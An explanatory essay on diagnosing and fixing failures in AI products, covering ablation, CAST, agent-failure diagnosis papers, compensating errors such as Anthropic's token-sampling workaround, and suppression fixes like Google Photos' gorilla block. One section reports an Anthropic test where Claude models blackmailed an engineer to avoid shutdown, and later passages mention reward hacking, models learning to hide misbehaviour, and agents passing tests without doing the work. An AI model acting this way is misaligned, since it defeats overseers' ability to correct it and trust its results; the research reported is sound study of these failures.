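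Testing a system prompt by ablation takes hours. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without its instruction against goblins, so any user can run that test. Running ChatGPT without the Nerdy prompt would have removed most of the goblins in those conversations, and a team might well have stopped investigating at that point.

Testing the reward signal is far more expensive because the team has to retrain the model without it. OpenAI doesn't report doing so. It bases its conclusion on the concentration of goblins in one personality, the scores the reward gave, and the parallel rise in goblins with and without the prompt. These findings support each other, and the explanation is probably right. Still, training a smaller model twice, with and without the reward, would have provided stronger evidence.

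Ablation can also miss a real cause when two causes can each produce the failure, because the failure stops only when the team removes both. If OpenAI had removed the reward but kept the old example answers, the next model would probably still have mentioned goblins, and the team could have wrongly concluded that the reward was not a cause.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first define the harm and the limits the system should have stayed within. They draw a diagram of the people, rules and programs that were supposed to enforce those limits, and the information each one received. For each part of the diagram, they ask what it did and why that made sense at the time. They then look for problems across the whole organisation,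 such as poor communication or pressure to release, and recommend changes.

For the goblins, the controls would include reviewing new reward signals, checking outputs before reuse, testing before release, and collecting reports from users and staff. OpenAI's account covers these only in part. No test score collapsed and no training measurement jumped, so staff had none of the usual warnings to investigate. In November they looked at the right word but had a sensible reason not to worry about it. The account doesn't explain who decided to reuse the outputs or whether anybody checked them for verbal habits.

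A CAST investigation would probably have recommended auditing reward signals and reused outputs for every model. OpenAI did build new auditing tools as a result of its own investigation. CAST takes more time than the other methods, and it requires interviews with people who may be worried about blame. It also wouldn't have proved that the reward favoured goblins, because that required comparing the scores.

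The table summarises the comparison. The last column is an estimate, since OpenAI didn't run the methods side by side.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Where a team would probably have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | A few people who know the product | Every path except one | The Nerdy prompt, or perhaps the reward |
| Cause-and-effect diagram | People from several teams | Which causes are real | A list of untested suspects |
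| Fault tree | Detailed knowledge of the system | Loops and gradual changes | Two branches, one of them unexplained |
| Comparison over time | Dated records for separate groups | Delayed effects, simultaneous changes | The fall in mentions in March |
| Ablation or re-running | A way to change one part and repeat the run | Causes that can replace each other | The prompt, unless it paid for retraining |
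| CAST | Interviews, documents and time | The exact technical mechanism | Missing checks on rewards and reused outputs |

No method on this list would have been enough on its own. A sensible order is to split the data by group, draw the possible causes as a tree, run ablations on the ones that are easy to test, and use the questions from CAST to find out why nobody caught the failure earlier.

### Automated diagnosis of agent failures

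An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and a company may have thousands of failed runs. A language model can read the record of each run and name a cause, but its answers are unreliable. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, attributed only 18.15% of failures correctly. Newer models may do better. The paper's own system converts the record into a structured graph, then checks it for ten types of failure, such as stopping too early or repeating a step. Its accuracy on the paper's dataset was between 28% and 54%. The researchers planted the errors in that dataset so they knew the right answers, but real failures may be messier.

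Bi and colleagues also point out that the first mistake in a run may not be the one that matters, because capable agents often correct their early mistakes. The system therefore looks for the error that best explains the bad result, and that error may come much later in the run.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of failures. A language model reads a failed run and proposes what the agent did wrong and under what condition. The system then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the file format, and gives them to the same agent. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but did not save its report, the new task might be to query a database and save the result. The researchers ran 22 combinations of models and agent software and collected 1,244 explained failures.

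Of the 119 explanations tested, 48 (40.3%) described behaviour that did not recur in any of the new tasks. Only 20 (16.8%) met the criterion for a recurring behaviour, which required at least three new tasks and the same error in two thirds of them. Another 26 described behaviour that recurred less often, and 25 had too few new tasks to judge. Those 48 are about half of the 94 explanations that had enough new tasks to judge.

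This is a useful warning against redesigning an agent because of one failed run. But an error that doesn't recur may still have caused the original failure. A recurring error also doesn't prove that the suspected condition is responsible, because every new task keeps that condition. Huang and colleagues would also need tasks without it to see whether the error disappears.

The same study shows that failures with the same symptom can have many different causes. Of 961 failures, 264 fell into the broad category of incomplete work, but when the system grouped failures by cause, they were spread over 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action and never taken it, while others had kept researching until time ran out. Telling the agent to finish its work is therefore unlikely to fix all of these failures.

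The tests also need checking. The researchers' software tried to build a test environment 1,451 times. Basic checks rejected 349 of the results, and a reviewing agent rejected another 638, often because an agent could pass the test without doing the work. A team that skipped this review would have blamed or praised agents for results caused by faulty tests.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates counterfactual re-running. For each step of a failed run, a language model suggests up to three small corrections. The system substitutes a correction for the original step and repeats the later steps. If the run succeeds, it marks that step as a cause and keeps the smallest correction that worked. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% for school mathematics problems and 21.9% for difficult questions that required web searches, where the missing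 information was often not in the record.

These results overstate what a company could expect in live use. On the two web-browsing benchmarks, the system had a language model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of repeating the later steps. A manual check found that this prediction was right for about nine in ten of the repairs the model accepted. More importantly, the model that suggested corrections was given the right answer, which a company investigating a customer's complaint often doesn't know. The model was told not to use this directly, but performance on the hard search questions fell by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer.

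Changing a step can also rescue a run even if that step was not at fault. If an agent misreads a document at step 3, a correction at step 9 may still produce the right answer. A team could intervene at either step, but only step 3 contains the original mistake. The method used by Bonagiri and colleagues is therefore good for finding possible repairs but weaker for finding causes. Its detailed logs also came with lower accuracy on the mathematics problems. Agents that had to record each step in a fixed format got 75.0% right, compared with 88.1% for a model that answered freely, and the repairs only made up the difference.

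### Objections from hospitals and engineering

US hospitals have had to use root-cause analysis on their most serious accidents since 1997, so they have the longest record of its weaknesses. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) first object to the name, which suggests that a failure has one root. They describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon there chose the wrong lens for another patient.

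Investigators also know the outcome, which affects which decisions look important. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the engineer John Allspaw argues that the SEC's order on Knight's runaway trading shows which rules the firm broke but doesn't explain the accident. Statements such as "they should have checked the eighth server" describe something that didn't happen and don't explain why skilled people acted as they did with the information and time they had. People also ignore procedures on days when nothing goes wrong, so a rule broken before an accident is weak evidence of its cause. Allspaw asks readers whether they would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if the firm had lost $1,000 instead of $460 million.

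The 175% rise in November was, at the time, one result from a check of several verbal habits. A team that fully investigated every such increase would have little time for other work. After the goblins spread, it became easy to misjudge the rise as a warning that OpenAI missed.

A third complaint is that investigations end in weak actions. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from one large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the team proposed no change. The other 106 averaged 4.7 proposals each, most commonly training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written" and proposed emphasising it again at staff meetings. Surgeons kept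 leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case.

Hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of proposals, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. Investigators are often local staff with a deadline, and they may settle on a cause that is convenient for everyone and within the hospital's power to change, rather than one such as a supplier's badly designed equipment.

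Kellogg and colleagues studied one hospital and had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many objects surgeons would have left behind without the analyses. They also didn't show that stronger actions would have prevented the repeats, and they say that no trial has tested whether the process works. Weak proposals were common at the hospital and accidents recurred after them. It is plausible but unproven that the accidents recurred because the proposals were weak.

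### Replies, and the ranking of actions by strength

Defenders of root-cause analysis accept most of these criticisms and try to improve the method. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), guidance from an American panel of safety specialists, agrees that the term is misleading because accidents generally have many contributing factors. It keeps the name but adds "and action", hence the "2". It also rejects "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained person made a mistake while working normally, somebody else will probably make it too, so investigators should ask what made the mistake easy.

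The objection about hindsight is weaker for software. Nobody can repeat August 1, 2012 with a different technician, but a team can repeat a chatbot conversation with a different prompt to test a claim about what would have happened. Allspaw's criticism still holds for people's decisions, such as why a reviewer approved a reward signal. In that case, it is better to ask what the reviewer could see than what the reviewer should have done.

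The guidance ranks actions from weak to strong. An action is stronger when it depends less on people remembering to do the right thing. The hospital examples below come from *RCA2*. The AI examples extend this principle by treating reliance on a model to follow an instruction like reliance on a person to remember.

| Strength | Hospital examples | Comparable changes to an AI product |
|---|---|---|
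| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector; a simpler process | The order system checks the refund date; the team removes a faulty reward |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate a dose independently; software alerts; more staff | Two people assess a case separately; the program flags unusual refunds |
| Weaker | One person reviews another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | A person reviews the model's answer; a line in the system prompt; a disclaimer |

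Companies often promise that a person will review an AI model's decisions, but in this ranking, a reviewer who sees the first answer is a weaker safeguard than a second person who works out the answer independently. Retraining a model belongs higher in the table than retraining staff because it changes the system itself, although it can have side effects.

By this standard, removing the reward and filtering the training data were strong actions against the goblins, because neither relies on later models following an instruction. OpenAI's instruction in Codex was a weak one. The National Patient Safety Foundation allows weak actions as temporary measures but asks for at least one strong or intermediate action from every investigation. It also asks for one named person to be responsible for each action and for at least one measurement of each. For the goblins, the measurement could be the number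 of creature words per 100,000 answers in the next model, with and without a playful prompt.

The ranking comes from long practice in industrial safety, but Kellogg and colleagues say that hospitals still need validated tools for choosing solutions. The ranking also rates only how reliably an action will work, so a team can take a strong action against the wrong cause. If the online shop programmed its order system to block every refund, the rule would be simple, automatic and impossible to forget, but the 600 customers a week with a valid claim would not get their money back.

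## When correcting the faulty part makes the whole worse

A team can correct a real fault and still end up with a worse product. This happens when another part of the product has an error that offsets the fault. Such pairs are called compensating errors. While both remain, the product works well enough that nobody looks for either, and correcting one exposes the other.

Compensating errors often arise because a later part has been adjusted to fit an earlier part's mistakes. An engineer may adjust the later part until the final output looks right, or training may do the same thing automatically.

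### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the invented online shop allows refunds for 30 days after purchase, and its order system checks them in two steps. A counter is supposed to count the days since purchase, and a second component compares that number with a limit. But the counter starts at delivery, five days later. When staff noticed refunds going out 35 days after purchase, an engineer lowered the limit from 30 to 25 without checking the counter. If every parcel takes exactly five days to arrive, every decision is now correct.

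A year later, another engineer finds and corrects the error in the counter. In this example, 12 customers each week ask for a refund on day 26 after purchase, 12 on day 27, and so on.

| Counter starts at | Limit | Wrong refusals per week | Wrong approvals per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 25 days | 0 | 0 |
| Purchase | 25 days | 60 | 0 |
| Delivery | 30 days | 0 | 60 |
| Purchase | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

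If the team corrects only the counter, the system refuses everyone who asks between days 26 and 30, which is 5 × 12 = 60 customers. The team might conclude that the correction was a mistake and undo it, when it was actually incomplete.

Correcting one of two opposite errors doesn't always do harm. If the engineer had lowered the limit only to 28, the system would have wrongly approved three days' worth of customers before the correction and wrongly refused two days' worth after it. When errors add like this, correcting one makes the result worse only if the other was cancelling more than half of it. For errors *a* and *b* that vary from case to case, removing *a* raises the average squared error when the average of *a*² + 2*ab* is negative.

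Leaving both errors in place isn't a good solution either, because parcels don't all take five days. If one took eight, the old system would approve a refund until day 33, and if one took two, it would refuse after day 27. The errors would also stop cancelling out as soon as the shop changed its courier.

### The workaround Anthropic removed

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains a problem of this kind that Anthropic had in August 2025. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model picks one at random from the most likely ones.

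In December 2024 the company found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most likely token. This happened at temperature zero, a setting that should make the model always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.

By August 2025 Anthropic had found a cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4009 round to the same 16-bit number but to different 32-bit numbers. On August 26 Anthropic released new code that corrected the mismatch. It also removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the root cause.

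The mismatch was real, but there was a deeper fault. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly. Any inaccuracies should have affected only very unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chip was processing together. The December workaround had unintentionally been hiding this fault too.

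Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and some requests to Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution.

The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The faulty step also gave correct answers on ordinary processors. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Two unrelated faults were causing complaints at the same time. One sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server in the worst hour.

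To fix the problem permanently, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which turned out to be much faster than it used to be, and moved more of the arithmetic to 32 bits. It accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The engineers had good reason to think they had found the cause, since they had a short program that reproduced the December problem. But the program showed only that this cause could produce the problem, and there may have been others. They could have released the new code with the workaround still in place and removed the workaround a few days later. If quality had dropped only after the second step, they would have known to investigate the workaround's removal.

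### Entanglement and correction cascades

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described the general problem a decade earlier and called it entanglement. A trained model combines its inputs, so a change in one input can alter how much all the others matter. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if one input has always been too high, the model has probably adjusted to that, and correcting the input without retraining can make the model's predictions worse.

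Entanglement also affects systems in which several models vote. Suppose three models classify the same ten pictures. Model A is wrong on pictures 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6 and 7. No two models are wrong on the same picture, so the majority is always right. A new version of A is wrong only on pictures 4 and 6. A's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but B is also wrong on picture 4 and C on picture 6, so the majority is now wrong on both and the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

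A correction cascade is a stack of models in which each one corrects the output of the one below. Teams build them because training a small correction is quicker than training a new model for a slightly different task. But each model learns to correct the particular errors of the one below, so improving a single model can make the whole stack worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". They recommend training the original model to handle the different cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model. They draw on experience at Google and don't measure how often such deadlocks occur.

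*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of correcting individual parts of an image-captioning system. A detector listed the things it recognised in a picture, a language model turned the list into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each part's output for 1,000 pictures, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

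Before any corrections, people found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most.

When the workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can do harm. In one picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the computer removed and the real objects marked as certain, the system wrote a worse caption, about a person with glasses holding the bear. Nushi and colleagues think the language model gave a bear wearing glasses too low a probability, so it added a person. *Feature Interactions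 on Steroids* (2021) accepts this explanation as plausible but warns that the cause is hard to establish. It also notes that Baidu's self-driving system Apollo combined 18 models, which leaves far more room for such effects than the captioning system's three.

### When retraining the other parts doesn't help

Retraining the later parts of a system after correcting an earlier one can still leave the whole system worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes the results to detectors for cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on the test the researchers had chosen for it. After they retrained the detectors, one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and another from 33.6 to 32.8 on a standard score where higher is better.

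The likely reason is that the new distance model was better at close range and worse further away, where most of the cars were. Its average had improved because of cases that mattered little to the car detectors. The better car detector scored 68.1 when given perfect distances, so the team had reason to work on distance errors.

One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the new distance model, even though the researchers tested it only on people within 20 metres. The detector had also trained on distant people, whose positions were now less accurate, and this apparently interfered with what it learned about people nearby. The new distance model helped only after the researchers limited the training data to nearby people. It then raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2.

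Users can also adjust to a system's faults. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows from a year's experience that a program's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. A new version raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

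In one experiment, paid workers played an online game with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time, and they could learn from experience when to ignore it. After 75 rounds, an update made the adviser right 85% of the time. Workers and adviser together did better than with no update if the new version introduced no new kinds of mistake, but worse if it made mistakes in situations where the old version had been reliable.

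Bansal and colleagues also propose measuring the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version still gets right. In six tests on crime, credit and hospital data, they retrained a model on 5,000 examples instead of 200. Overall performance improved every time, but this share was only 40% to 76%.

### A test on a four-part agent

Many current agents make several language model calls in sequence. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, researchers almost always improve one module at a time and have hardly studied how the modules affect each other. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) asked whether the module most responsible for an agent's failures is also the best one to repair.

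The agent handled the retail tasks in τ-bench, the test with simulated customers, using four modules. A query rewriter restated the customer's request, a planner worked out what the customer wanted, a router chose a tool such as "cancel order", and a response generator wrote the reply.

To measure blame, the researchers replaced one module's output with an answer from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reran the later modules. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each module's output a severity score *s* from 0 (no fault) to 0.99. The researchers combined the scores into a failure index, *F* = −Σ ln(1 − *s*). A module with a severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the index, and one with 0.95 adds 3.0. A module's blame is how much the index falls when the stronger model's answer replaces its output.

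Across 500 diagnosis tasks with GPT-4o mini, the router had the highest blame score, at 1.018, followed by the planner (0.817), the response generator (0.589) and the query rewriter (0.357). The router also ranked first with two other models, and on 37 airline tasks.

Yoon and Kim then tried to repair a module by adding five of its worst mistakes from the diagnosis tasks to its prompt, each with the input, the wrong output and the right one. They tested the repaired agent on up to 111 new tasks. In the table, a positive change means the agent got worse.

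| Model | Test tasks | Failure index before | Change with corrections at the router | Change with corrections at the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 111 | 3.687 | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | 3.533 | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | 3.601 | −0.013 | −0.402 |

For GPT-4o mini, the harm from repairing the router was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.036), as was the difference between the two repairs (*p* = 0.008). The gain from repairing the rewriter was not significant (*p* = 0.086). Qwen showed the same pattern more strongly, on fewer tasks. Llama showed no harm from repairing the router, and the difference between its two repairs could be due to chance.

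The researchers also tried two other repairs to GPT-4o mini's router. They had GPT-5 rewrite its instructions and, separately, replaced the model inside it with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both repairs barely changed the failure index, so the harm was specific to the earlier kind of correction.

Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adjusted to the router's usual mistakes, so changing its output disrupted them. As evidence, they compare rerunning the router on better input with keeping its old output. Rerunning it helped in 98.2% of tasks for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen, the two models that the router corrections harmed, and in none for Llama. But this comparison mostly measures whether the router uses better input, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

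Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. With the corrections in its prompt, GPT-4o mini's router chose the right first tool in 37 of the 111 tasks, down from 42. Qwen's fell from 22 to 12 of 49. Choosing the tool is the router's job, so the corrections made the router itself worse. If compensating errors had been the cause, the router should have improved while the agent as a whole got worse. When the researchers gave the agent the stronger model's router output on the test tasks, GPT-4o mini's failure index fell by 2.007, far more than with any other repair. The later modules evidently worked well with correct router output.

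The examples may have been a poor match for the test. GPT-4o mini chose the right first tool in 97.6% of the diagnosis tasks but only 37.8% of the test tasks, so the two sets were very different. Qwen also received corrections of GPT-4o mini's mistakes instead of its own.

The study therefore gives good evidence that the most blamed module can be a bad place for a particular repair, but weak evidence that compensating errors are the reason. It tested repairs on one benchmark with one arrangement of modules, and examined only the agent's first action. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to such changes. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, such as planning and memory. On one set of questions, the best smaller combination beat the full set by 32% with a small model and 19% with a larger one, but had almost no advantage with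 Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Liu added and removed components rather than correcting them.

Modules can come to depend on each other when developers train them together. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes systems in which training rewards only the final answer. A module can drift from its assigned job while the system's accuracy stays the same or even rises. If a developer later replaces that module with one that does only the assigned job, the system may no longer work as well.

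### Testing the whole product and recording workarounds

A team should test every correction on the whole product, even if the corrected part clearly does better on its own. The test should include cases that worked before, and the team should count how many now fail. At the shop, testing 50 old refund conversations from days 26 to 30 would have exposed the wrong limit, because the system would have refused the refund in every one.

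If a correction improves the part but makes the product worse, the team should look for a second error before abandoning the correction. If it suspects two errors, it can test all four combinations of correcting or leaving each one, as in the shop's table. It may have to hold back a good correction until the other is ready and release both together.

The team can also try out a correction before building it. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 to have people correct all three parts of the caption system for 1,000 pictures and judge the results. But a test with perfect output shows only the most a team could gain by correcting a part. Perfect distances would have greatly improved the car detectors that Wu and colleagues studied, and correct tool choices did greatly improve Yoon and Kim's agent. Yet the repairs the researchers made to those parts did harm. A better test uses a correction about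 as good as the one the team can build.

Workarounds need a written record because the people who remove them are often not the people who added them. The record should include:

- the problem that led to the workaround, with examples that reproduce it
- the suspected cause, and how sure the team is
- everything the workaround changes, including cases that were already fine
- other faults that would produce the same problem, and that the workaround would therefore hide
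- the tests to repeat once it is gone

The fourth entry would have been the useful one for Anthropic. Its workaround dealt with cases where the most likely token was missing, so it could hide any fault that dropped that token. Before removing the workaround, the engineers could have checked each step that handled the token, including approximate top-k.

Some workarounds become unnecessary with newer models. In Anthropic's work on coding agents that run for hours, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it approached what it treated as its memory limit, so the developers regularly started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developers dropped the restarts. A developer later tried to simplify the system by cutting many components at once, but it performed worse, and it was hard to tell which of them had mattered. The developer then switched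 to removing one component at a time.

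## Fixes aimed at the symptom: suppression and overcorrection

Anthropic's workaround for dropped tokens unintentionally hid a second fault for eight months. Teams also use masking fixes on purpose, suppressing an unwanted behaviour instead of removing its cause. Suppression is often the quickest response to a public failure and sometimes the best one available, but it makes the remaining fault harder to see. A fix aimed at a symptom can also overcorrect, as the online shop's ban on promising refunds did.

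### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos, released in May 2015, labels what it recognises in users' pictures so that they can search for them. Within weeks, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

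The cause was probably in the training data. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) cites two former employees who worked on the technology and said that Google had trained it on too few photos of Black people. They also said that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before release. Removing a label does not correct either mistake.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked, and the app could find a capuchin monkey if the user typed only "capuchin".

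Five years later, The New York Times repeated the test with 44 pictures. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, although the collection included all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. Apple's photo app behaved similarly. Google said it had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit didn't outweigh the risk of harm. The block had apparently expanded from one word in 2015 to the names of most primates.

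Google may have repaired the recognition system but kept the block, which prevents users from finding out whether the repair worked. It told the newspaper that it had made its image collections more diverse. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo, Lens didn't name the animal but brought up pictures of other gorillas, so the software could evidently recognize gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated that both companies could now distinguish primates from people but feared another mistake.

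Similar errors appeared in other Google products. A former employee told the newspaper that years after the Photos failure, a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that Google fixed this before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google labelling service labelled an infrared thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. These are isolated cases in different systems and don't prove a shared cause, but a block in one app could not have prevented either of them.

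It is less clear whether the block has remained in place since 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, says it remained nearly a decade after the incident but doesn't describe a test. Google has since begun using its Gemini models for some Photos searches, so the 2023 results may not apply to the current app.

### Word lists that passed the test for bias

Suppression can also happen inside a model, where there is no missing search result to notice. An early case involved word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They were a standard part of language software in the 2010s. One widely used set, learned from news articles, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

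Researchers who wanted to remove such associations measured the gender bias of a word *w* as *w* · (*he* − *she*), which shows how much closer the word is to "he" than to "she". A 2016 method set this quantity to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so it changed "nurse" but left "queen" alone. A 2018 method trained new embeddings that gathered the gender information into a single number, which developers could leave out. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias.

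Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used a different test for the bias in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had a program sort them into two groups using only the corrected embeddings. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the 2016 method, down from 99.9% before the correction, and for 85.6% with the 2018 method, down from 100%. Random sorting would match about 50%.

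They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was about 89% after the first correction, compared with 98% on the uncorrected embeddings, and 97% after the second, compared with 99%.

The bias survived because the corrections barely changed how close most words were to each other. Suppose each word has just two numbers, one for its position between "she" and "he" and one summarising the words it tends to appear with.

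| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| mechanic | (0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

After the correction, none of the four words is closer to "he" than to "she". But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so the second number still separates the two pairs. A program that ranks job applications could learn to use that number to favour typically male words, without ever using "he".

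Because Gonen and Goldberg tested words and didn't build such a program, they showed that the information was available but not how much harm it would do. Their argument about measurement is stronger. The gender direction was a good indicator of bias until researchers made it the target of the correction. After that, a score of zero showed only that the correction had worked as designed.

### Training on cases like the test

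Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with a test in which a Claude model works as an agent in an invented company and faces an ethical dilemma. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts to correct this.

The obvious first step was to generate thousands of dilemmas structured like those in the test. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training text reduced it to about 1%.

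Direct training of this kind almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. After the training, a low score on the test no longer meant that the model would behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

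The researchers considered three possible explanations for the original failure: the safety training accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, other training had a harmful side effect, or the safety training left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model seemed to draw on text about AI systems from its earlier training, including science fiction.

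Based on this diagnosis, the researchers developed a better remedy by writing conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These conversations improved the test score as much as the largest set of imitation dilemmas did, with 28 times less text. The resulting model also did best on the audits. Because the conversations don't resemble the test, a good score on it is still informative. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

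Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but blackmail was a sign of a broader problem. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they acknowledge that their audits can't cover every situation in which a model might do harm.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could learn different values from the same good examples. This is another reason to be careful with good results on familiar cases, since a team can see which values a model has learned only when it handles a new kind of case.

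A November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, which means gaming the score used in training, found that later safety training improved the model's behaviour in chats but not in agent tasks. A company that tested only chats would have concluded that the problem was solved. More generally, penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide them.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards

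Many AI products calculate a score and act when it passes a threshold. A spam filter, a fraud detector and a car that brakes for obstacles all work this way. If users complain about false alarms, the quickest fix is to raise the threshold.

Suppose an automated car meets 10,000 harmless objects and 100 hazards. Its software gives each one a danger score, and the car brakes when the score is above a threshold. Harmless objects score 30 on average and hazards 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

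| Detector | Threshold | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 668 | 7 |
| Original | 50 | 228 | 16 |
| Original | 55 | 62 | 31 |
| Improved | 55 | 62 | 7 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 55 removes more than 90% of the false alarms. Passengers will notice the smoother ride, but not the increase in missed hazards from 7 to 31, at least until a missed hazard causes harm. In the last row, engineers have improved the detector so that hazards score 70 on average, and this is the only change that reduces false alarms without increasing missed hazards.

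The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 prevents 166 false alarms but adds 15 missed hazards, which is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for spam filtering, but it is unlikely for pedestrian detection.

A delay works much like a higher threshold. If the car waits before it brakes, many false alarms will clear in the meantime, but the car will also respond late to every real hazard.

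### Uber's test car in Tempe, March 2018

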